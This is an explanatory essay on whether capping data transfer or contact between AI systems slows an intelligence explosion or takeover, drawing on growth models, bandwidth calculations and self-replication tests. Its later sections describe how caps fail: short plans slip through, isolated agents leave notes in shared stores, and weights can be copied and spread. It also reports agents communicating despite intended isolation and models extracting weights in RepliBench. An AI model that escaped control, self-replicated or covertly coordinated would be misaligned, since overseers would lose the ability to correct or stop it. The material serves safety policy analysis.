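# Whether limiting communication between AI systems lowers the risk of a rapid takeover

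## The intelligence-explosion argument and what AI systems send one another

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, with each gain speeding the next, until progress outpaces human research. The idea dates to the 1960s. Most concern about it is over takeover, in which AI systems gain control over people or institutions and people cannot regain it. Several versions of the argument rely on how easily computer programs exchange information. People share what they know by talking and writing, whereas two copies of a program can share it as data, over cables that carry billions of bytes a second. Would limiting what AI systems can send one another slow an intelligence explosion or make it less dangerous?

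Capping the speed of data transfer between AI systems can make it slower and more expensive for them to pool what they learn. A cap does much less to hinder the one-off copying of a finished model, and very little to stop a short message that settles a joint plan. Rules about which systems may communicate with each other address joint action more directly, but they work only as long as the systems find no way around them.

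### The argument step by step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good had sketched the same loop a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed to educate a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed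 that this would happen in 1978.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added rates and stages to the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The researcher Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014). In her summary, Bostrom sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Effort rises once AI reaches human level, because success attracts interest and money. It rises faster after the "crossover", when the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement. Difficulty may fall at about the same time, since a project can buy more hardware and a system that reads quickly can absorb much of what people have written. Bostrom concludes that going from human level to radically beyond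 it would probably take between minutes and years, though he does not exclude decades or centuries.

Set out as premises, with the loss of control included, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research.
2. Their improvements make them better at AI research, and past some point most further progress comes from the AI itself.
3. Capability then rises faster than people can monitor or correct it.
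4. At least one of the resulting systems has aims that conflict with human control, and the means to act on them.
5. People lose control and cannot regain it.

*Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014) divides Bostrom's scenario for the last two steps into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more useful in improving itself. In the second, it becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and the intelligence explosion follows. In the third, it prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. In the fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

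The feedback step has drawn much of the criticism. Grace rewrote Bostrom's chapter as ten explicit statements and did not think the argument held. The statement she found most controversial was that either growth becomes explosive before the crossover or the crossover is close. In her example, if Google's engineers make search 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak to notice, and such loops stay weak until a project supplies a large share of its own inputs. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The writer Kevin Kelly expects faster thinking to be held up by processes that are slow for other reasons.

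The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued for it from human history, where a fairly small increase in brain size preceded an enormous increase in what the species could do. In a review that Grace quotes, Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect.

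Only parts of the intelligence-explosion argument require communication between AI systems. Good and Bostrom wrote largely about one machine at a time, and one machine with enough hardware could in principle redesign itself without sending anything to another. Communication becomes important when many systems share the research, because they have to divide tasks and pass on results. Bostrom calls a system made up of smaller, interacting intellects a collective superintelligence, and Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, notes that it generally has more communication overhead than a single fast intellect. The feedback step also requires communication when there are many copies, because an improvement found by one doesn't help the others until they receive it. Outrunning human oversight depends on speed and doesn't in itself require communication, but escape requires a channel out of the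 computers on which the system runs.

Good saw in 1962 that it can be hard to say what counts as one system. He thought it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they acted as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech. If the communication were tight enough, in his view, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The question now has practical importance because a large model runs on many chips that exchange data at every step of the calculation. A cap on the links between chips therefore mostly restricts communication within what an ordinary user would call one AI, while a rule about conversations between chatbots restricts communication between separate AIs. There is no reason to expect these two limits to have the same effect.

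### Hinton's version: copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, bases his argument on how current models learn rather than on redesign. A model is a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error and calculates a gradient, the set of small corrections to the weights that would reduce the error. It applies the corrections and repeats the procedure many times. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the corrections come from a score for how well an attempt turned out, rather than from comparing the output with a given example. Inference means running the trained model to get output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so talking to people does not improve the model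 unless its developer trains it again.

Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers keep the program separate from the machine, so exactly the same model can run on many machines and outlast any of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal. The knowledge in a brain, or in a low-power analog computer that exploits the quirks of its own circuits, is lost when that hardware dies or fails. A newer device can acquire the knowledge by imitating the older one's outputs, but Hinton describes this as slow and painful. Identical digital copies can share knowledge much faster. Thousands of them can each study different data, compute how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy learns something from all the data. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times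 more than any one person.

In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. *Mindmeld*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, puts human speech at about 39 bits a second in any language. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take about 800 years of nonstop talking.

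The raw numbers exaggerate a real contrast. The number of bits that two copies send doesn't measure how much either learns, since many of the corrections in a gradient may be tiny or redundant. The LessWrong post similarly cites optical fibres that carry up to 10 terabits a second, but calls that figure probably a wild overestimate for communication between AIs, because the rate at which a system can process what it receives is a tighter limit, plausibly in the range of megabits a second. That range is a guess, but even one megabit a second is about 25,000 times the rate of speech, so Hinton's conclusion still holds after a very large reduction in the raw numbers.

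Averaging corrections works between copies of the same model because their weights correspond one to one, so models of different designs cannot simply pool their corrections this way. Developers set up this averaging during training to spread the work over many chips. Blocking the exchange among chatbots already in service would have little effect on them, since their weights are not changing. Blocking it during a training run would slow the training, delaying useful products along with dangerous ones.

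Hinton himself looks for safety in what a digital superintelligence wants. He writes that people probably could not stop one if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to.

### Shared learning, copying and coordinated action

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of the advantages of digital minds from Bostrom's book. Three items on the list depend on communication, each in a different way.

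The advantage Hinton describes is shared learning. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He adds that direct transfer requires a standard format, and that not every pair of machine intelligences could do it. Shared learning could raise the risk by speeding up the intelligence explosion, because the more experience the copies combine, the faster they all improve. It also requires repeated large transfers, so a limit on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, could hinder it.

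Copying an AI system needs one large transfer for each new site. Bostrom points out that software can duplicate quickly until it fills the available hardware, while every new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what the parents knew. Copying contributes to the growth of AI by adding to the research workforce. It also makes a model harder to control, because once the weights are on a computer the developer can't reach, the model can keep running there after the developer switches off the original. A slow link delays the transfer but can't undo it.

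Coordinated action means that several AI systems work toward a common aim. Human groups waste much of their effort because their members want different things, and Bostrom suggests that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. The messages they need to coordinate can be as short as a date and an instruction, which take up a few dozen bytes. Any cap low enough to block such messages would also make the network unusable for ordinary work.

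AI systems could take over by coordinating, without an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* recalls an older argument that AI systems might overpower humanity through a superhuman ability to cooperate, even if they could never become superhumanly intelligent. Davis's objection to Bostrom is much weaker against this argument, which doesn't assume that a more intelligent mind is automatically more powerful. Many systems of roughly human ability, already at work in companies and governments, might together have enough access to do what none could do alone, and slowing AI research would not remove that possibility.

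One reader of Bostrom, commenting beneath *Superintelligence 8*, argues that if humans became dominant through better cultural transmission more than individual brainpower, we should worry more about AI with more bandwidth, better languages and better storage than about AI with greater individual skill. Another commenter replies that returns to better transmission may already be diminishing, and that a lack of better algorithms had been holding AI back. Neither offers data, but limiting communication would be much more valuable if the first commenter is right.

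AI systems also may not cooperate better than people do. Another commenter on the coordination post notes that people have long tried hard to solve coordination problems, with limited success, and expects these problems to be among the last to be solved. Bostrom's copy clan avoids them only if the copies share a goal. Identical weights do not guarantee that, because two copies of one model can serve rival companies under opposite instructions.

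Limiting communication between AI systems might not prevent a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, because they could exempt their own systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this risk alongside takeover by misaligned AI.

### What passes between systems, and what a limit can restrict

AI systems send one another four kinds of data. The first is weights, which are the model itself. Anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run a copy. The second is gradients, which are corrections to the weights. In the simplest arrangement, each weight has its own correction, so a full gradient contains as many numbers as the model, and the machines in a training run exchange one at every step.

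Internal states, which engineers call activations, are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The chips that jointly run a model constantly exchange them. One model could also pass them to another without either having to put everything into words. *Mindmeld* describes this as a step towards a literal merging of minds. It notes that a state that means something in one model may not transfer well to another, but that training could improve the fit. Messages are text, computer code and files, usually in forms that a person can also read. AI agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools such as a computer or a browser, ordinarily communicate through messages.

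These do not match the three routes one to one. Weights are used for copying, but copies can also learn together by periodically averaging all their weights. Messages are used for coordination, but a developer can also train one model on text that another has written. This is the digital counterpart of the learning by imitation that Hinton considers so slow in brains. A rule that allowed only messages would therefore slow shared learning considerably but not end it.

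A limit on communication can restrict the data rate, which pairs of systems may talk, the form of their messages, or contact of any kind. There are two main types of data rate limit. An interconnect limit caps the rate between AI chips or groups of chips, and affects training most. An egress limit caps the rate out of a data centre or secured network, mainly to make the theft or escape of weights slow enough for someone to notice. Both types slow large transfers but let short messages through.

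Some rules restrict which AI systems may communicate without limiting the size of their messages. An operator might let each agent report to a supervising program but forbid the agents to message one another, or might block communication between the agents that write code and those that check it. These rules are meant to stop a group of agents from forming a common plan, or at least to make every plan pass through a point where somebody can inspect it.

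Restrictions on the form of messages may require plain language, a fixed set of fields or a maximum length, so that people can follow the exchange and there is less room for hidden signals. Good's 1962 essay gives an early reason to doubt that such rules would last. Good wrote that people did not need to work out how the machines would communicate, since the machines would suggest the method themselves, which he saw as a convenience.

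Isolation, the strictest of the four, is meant to leave agents with no way to communicate with one another. It is hard to achieve because agents that can reach the same file store or website can leave notes there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. Even under perfect isolation, copies of one model would have the same weights and often the same instructions, so each could work out what the others were likely to do and act accordingly.

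## What growth models say about communication and self-improvement

Economists who study innovation use a version of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty that can be calculated. They model the rate of discovery as depending on how many people do research and how much they have already found. When AI systems do the research, each software improvement also enlarges the research workforce. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Limiting communication between the systems could change that balance, or it could leave the balance the same and only make progress take longer.

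Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, illustrate the balance with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware then runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow the process before then.

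### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard version of this model in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it does on a given amount of hardware, and let L stand for the number of researchers. With a constant θ (theta) for the general productivity of research, A improves at the rate

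dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research output rises when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 and about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. Output less than doubles in the second case because some of the researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, a loss that economists call "stepping on toes".

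The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, θ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts growth to about 71 per cent of its earlier rate. Ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are in roughly this position, and have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

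AI research differs because A affects L. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, h, then software that is twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers, so L = h · A. Putting this into the growth rate gives θ · h^λ · A^λ · A^(−β). The first two factors do not change as the software improves, so they can be combined into a single constant, c:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

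The growth rate rises with A if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio equals 1, A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, A still grows, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the toy model, λ is 1 in both cases, while β is about 1.6 when progress fades and about 0.6 when it accelerates.

### Where a communication limit enters

A limit on communication can lower c or λ. It would lower c if it slowed every step of research, for example by leaving chips idle while they wait for data. Halving c doubles the time needed to reach any given level of A, but growth that was accelerating still accelerates. The limit would lower λ if researchers who could not see one another's results repeated the same experiments. A lower λ can turn accelerating growth into decelerating growth.

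If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, a tenfold gain in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.1, or 1.26. If isolation reduces λ to 0.4, the same gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. The table shows how long successive tenfold gains take in each case, starting from A = 1. If c is 1 per year, A initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year if that rate held.

| Case | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
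|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: λ = 0.6, c = 1 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| Slower steps: λ = 0.6, c = 0.5 | 4.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Duplicated work: λ = 0.4, c = 1 | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 4.1 years | 5.2 years |

Either limit doubles the time to a thousandfold gain, from about five years to about ten. After that, the next tenfold gain takes two years with the lower c and the one after takes less, whereas with the lower λ the next takes five years and later ones take longer still. But the lower c delays progress more during the first few years, so a regulator who judged a limit by its immediate effect could choose to lower c, even though lowering λ slows later progress more.

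The table also understates the effect of a fall in λ because it holds c fixed. Since c contains h^λ, a lower λ also reduces the starting rate when many copies are already at work. A million copies achieve about 4,000 times as much as one copy at a λ of 0.6, but about 250 times as much at 0.4. The laboratory would therefore start about 16 times slower, before the shape of the curve had any effect. Eth and Davidson think such large numbers of copies are realistic, since training a model takes far more computing than running one. They estimate that the hardware needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the figure to reach many millions within a few years.

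*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a growth model with separate terms for the strength of the feedback, the rate at which further improvement gets harder, and the delay before a gain in capability makes research more productive. A slow communication link could lengthen that delay by holding up the delivery of a new AI model to the machines that will use it. It could also prolong training, which already takes months for a large model. Eth and Davidson count training time among the main obstacles to a very fast acceleration, though they expect better algorithms to shorten it.

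Nobody has measured how bandwidth affects λ. The values 0.6 and 0.4 are illustrations, and nobody knows what data rate would change λ from one to the other. The closest published discussion is a footnote in which Eth and Davidson predict that AI researchers will step on one another's toes less than people do, because a system can duplicate itself after making a plan and copies can share databases, as in Bostrom's example. They do not estimate how large this advantage is. Experiments on teams of AI agents are indirect evidence at best, since they test how communication affects particular tasks rather than how output changes as a workforce grows from a thousand copies to a million.

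Limits on which agents may communicate might affect λ more than limits on how fast they do, because a few lines of text are enough to tell a researcher that an experiment has already been run and how it turned out. A cap that blocks gradients but allows text might therefore leave λ almost unchanged. A ban on contact between research agents could lower λ a good deal without slowing any link, but it would also prevent much of the useful work that companies run many agents at once to do.

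Software progress can still be fast even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the software first doubles in a month and λ/β is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in slightly less than a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the annual improvement that leading systems now get from better software and more hardware combined. With a ratio of 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A limit on communication that lowered the ratio from 3 to 0.7 would give people much more time to respond, but they would still face fast progress from systems that could already do all AI research.

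### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β from past software progress, when people did the research. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r and define it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If software has improved faster than cumulative effort has grown, r is above 1.

The estimate they consider most relevant comes from the research group Epoch AI and covers image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people who wrote papers covering both computer vision and deep learning (the use of large neural networks). Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Even that range may be too narrow, because the number of researchers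 doesn't measure changes in their average productivity.

Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a cruder calculation for algorithms in general. Typical efficiency rose by 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution.

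Their own best guess of r for AI software is between about 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the direct estimates because they make two upward adjustments, each of which might double r. One is for techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. The other is for new abilities, which don't appear in a measure of how efficiently software does an old task. It is reasonable to adjust upward for both, but neither adjustment is based on a measurement of r itself. Without them, the image-recognition range includes values of r at which progress would fade as well as values at which it would accelerate.

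If r is 1.4 and β stays the same, a communication limit would have to cut λ by about 29 per cent to bring r down to 1. If r is 4, it would have to cut λ by 75 per cent. The estimates of r come from human research communities, so they already include the duplication that occurs among people who communicate by talking and publishing. If AI copies coordinate better than people, their r is higher than the historical figure. A limit that only removed this advantage would return r to the human level, which is still above 1 on the central estimate for image recognition. On that estimate, progress would fade only if the limit left AI researchers less coordinated than human scientists are now.

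### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing fast. Critics argue that this growth may explain much of the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the rest to experiments. If the supply of chips were fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

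Companies that spend efficiently divide their budget among inputs in proportion to how much a small percentage increase in each would add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing models. On that basis, 1 per cent more researchers with the same computing would add about a third of 1 per cent to research effort. The λ of 0.6 in the worked example would then fall to an effective 0.2, far below β, and growth would fade even without limits on communication.

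However, better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If the same hardware can run twice as many useful experiments whenever A doubles, researchers and experiments increase together and the full λ of 0.6 applies again. Eth and Davidson rely on this reply and add several others. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and learn more from each result. They could also work on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts, or run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

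The extrapolation argument works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that they may not be, since a test on a GPT-3-sized model may reveal little about the leading models once those are vastly larger. If useful experiments must grow along with the models, more efficient software may not allow any more of them.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. They estimate that better algorithms improved the efficiency of the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training hardware, and further gains would require more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who discuss this work, offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers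 may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected hardware to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds of algorithms and find many.

The direct evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experimental computing with labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

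Whether experiments or thinking and analysis are the bottleneck in AI research would affect which limits on communication are worth having. If experiments are the bottleneck, restricting messages between AI researchers would have little effect on speed, since the researchers are mostly waiting for chips. A cap on the links between chips could slow research more, because large experiments would take longer. If thinking and analysis are the bottleneck, restricting messages matters more. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, concludes that it is unknown whether computing or communication limits AI development more.

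Hardware is also unlikely to stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to the acceleration, or even sustain acceleration without better algorithms. Limiting what AI researchers send one another would not interrupt the loop, but a cap on chip links might weaken it by making each additional chip less useful for training.

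### How strong the feedback is now

The growth equation assumes that AI systems do all the research. Today people still do part of it, so doubling the quality of the software does not double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying λ/β by how much more capable models become when algorithms improve, and by how much research effort increases when models become more capable. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or hardware.

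They estimate that λ/β is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, and find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. On these figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

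The actual increase seems to be lower. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points comes to about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

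The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is uncertain. The 9 per cent is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimate that their productivity rose fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent a point. The 15 per cent threshold may also be too high. It relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a more recent estimate that covers the whole development process puts the gain at tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and leaving the other numbers unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used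 for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also stall after it starts. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, such as making code run faster on existing chips. If that code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI may improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of AI research, but slowly at messier ones. Such a system might accelerate AI research without soon gaining the political or practical skills a takeover could require. They note, however, that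 a narrow system might discover learning methods that extend its progress to other tasks.

Other measures point to a growing role for AI. Two of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a system can write a lot of code that nobody needs. The comparison of decisions is more informative, but it tests the judgement of only one model at a time.

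None of these measures isolates λ, because they record how much AI contributes to research rather than how much each additional copy adds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that would come closer, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing and compares their progress. The company could use AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. If it also varied what the AI researchers could send one another, the trial could show how much limiting communication lowers λ.

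## What it takes to copy a model, share learning or agree on a plan

A cap on data rates would delay shared learning, copying or coordination by roughly the size of the transfer divided by the speed of the link. A kilobyte (KB) here is a thousand bytes, and a megabyte (MB), gigabyte (GB) and terabyte (TB) are each a thousand times larger than the unit before.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. A full gradient has one number for each parameter, so at two bytes per number it takes up 1.342 TB. Each node, a group of chips that works on its own copy of the model, has to send and receive that much at every training step. Inference, which is running the trained model, needs far less traffic. A current AI chip produces at most about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces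 of words) a second, and a token takes up about two bytes, so a node of 72 chips puts out at most about 1.4 MB of text a second.

The table adds model weights of three sizes and a 10 KB plan, about 1,700 words of English. The largest model has 5 trillion parameters, and some leading models may be larger (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The smallest has 26 billion, like one of the models that Google lets anyone download. The 10,000 training steps are a round number for illustration.

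| Transfer | Size | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 gradient exchanges, 671 billion parameters | 13,420 TB | 4,250 years | 425 years | 155 days |
| One gradient exchange, 671 billion parameters | 1.342 TB | 155 days | 15.5 days | 22 minutes |
| Weights, 5 trillion parameters at two bytes | 10 TB | 3.2 years | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| Weights, 1 TB | 1 TB | 116 days | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
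| Weights, 26 billion parameters at two bytes | 52 GB | 6 days | 14 hours | 52 seconds |
| One second of text from a 72-chip node | 1.44 MB | 14 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| A plan | 10 KB | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |

### What a falling cap stops first

Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable length for one training step. A link has to carry about 134 GB/s in each direction to finish a gradient exchange in that time. At 1 GB/s the exchange takes 22 minutes, so 10,000 steps take about five months instead of 28 hours. The same link can still deliver a 1 TB model in 17 minutes and has about 700 times the capacity that the 72-chip node needs for its text. A cap at this level would make training across nodes very slow but barely affect copying or ordinary use.

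Copying also becomes slow at 1 MB/s, the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for their own small test cluster. At that rate, a 1 TB model takes 11.6 days to copy. But the cap begins to hinder useful work, since a fully loaded 72-chip node could send only about 70 per cent of the text it produces, although compression might make up the difference. At 100 KB/s the node could send only 7 per cent, and compression would not be enough.

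The 10 KB plan still takes only a tenth of a second to send at that rate. To delay it by a day, a regulator would have to lower the cap to about one byte every nine seconds, roughly a fortieth of the rate of human speech. At that cap, the node would need almost five months to send the text it produces in one second. Lowering the cap therefore stops gradient exchange first, then slows copying, and slows coordination only long after it has made the systems useless.

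### Ways to share learning with less data

Compression shortens these times but mostly preserves their order. Engineers often store weights at four bits per number instead of sixteen, usually with some loss of quality. A 1 TB model then shrinks to 250 GB and takes about three days to send at 1 MB/s. Gradient traffic can fall further. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a training method whose nodes exchange corrections only once every 500 steps, and total traffic fell about a hundredfold. With the same saving, the exchanges for 10,000 steps would take about a day and a half at 1 GB/s but about four years at 1 MB/s, which is still too slow to be practical.

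A developer can also train a small set of numbers and leave the rest of the model unchanged, as LoRA does. If that set were 1 per cent of the size of the model, one exchange would take 3.7 hours at 1 MB/s instead of 15.5 days. If the hundredfold saving also applied, all 10,000 steps would take 15.5 days. The combined saving may be smaller than this, and a model trained this way may learn less than one whose weights can all change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA, and they acknowledge that a cap may not work against it.

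They raise the same doubt about reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Copies at many sites could attempt tasks and send their attempts as text to one site, which would do all the training over its own fast internal links. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would come to about 20 GB, which would take less than six hours to send at 1 MB/s. Sending the improved model back out would take longer. At the same speed, each site would wait 11.6 days for each update to a model with 1 TB of weights, unless the training had changed only a small part of the model.

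Copies can also pass on what they have learned by writing it down, without changing any weights. In tests that Anthropic published in October 2026, small models left notes for later copies of themselves about how to set up a model on a new machine. Nolan reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. This result comes from a single task, and notes are unlikely to convey everything that training does. But a few pages of notes take no longer to send than a plan, so no practical cap on data rates would stop copies from sharing what they learn in this way.

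### A copy needs only one transfer

With a cap of 1 MB/s, a 1 TB model takes 11.6 days to reach a new site. The cap doesn't limit copying within the site, where a 1 GB/s network can make a second copy in 17 minutes. If there are enough machines and every copy sends itself to one more machine in each round, ten rounds produce 1,024 copies in less than three hours.

If a cap applies to each link separately, ten links can carry different parts of the model at the same time and deliver the whole in 28 hours. A cap on the combined traffic out of a building prevents this. Neither type of cap limits the copying of a model whose developer has published the weights, since anyone can download them elsewhere.

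Ordinary operation also requires large transfers, because an operator has to load a model onto its chips before using it. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, loading exceeded the 1 MB/s limit. They suggest allowing occasional bursts, measuring total traffic over a longer period, or passing all weights through a server that an outside inspector trusts. Allowing bursts could also let an unauthorised copy through. The trusted server is safer, because the inspector can check which model is about to enter the cluster, but it makes the system more complicated to run.

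A slow copy is also easier to notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the cybersecurity expert Jamieson O'Reilly argues that sending 100 GB through a company network for each new machine would be very conspicuous. At 1 MB/s, each transfer would take about 28 hours, but the delay helps much less if nobody is watching the traffic or nobody has the authority to cut the link.

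### What copying needs besides bandwidth

A copy of a large model also needs expensive hardware. Storing the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 17 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and running the model takes more memory. Someone has to pay for those chips or break into a data centre that has them. The copy then has to keep running without the hardware's owner shutting it down.

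*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the abilities a model needs to copy itself. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources such as money, getting the weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there for a long time. The models in the original study could rent machines from cloud companies and extract weights protected by simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial companies require and setting up copies that would last.

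AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at the later stages of installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. In AISI's earlier tests of seven models, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families.

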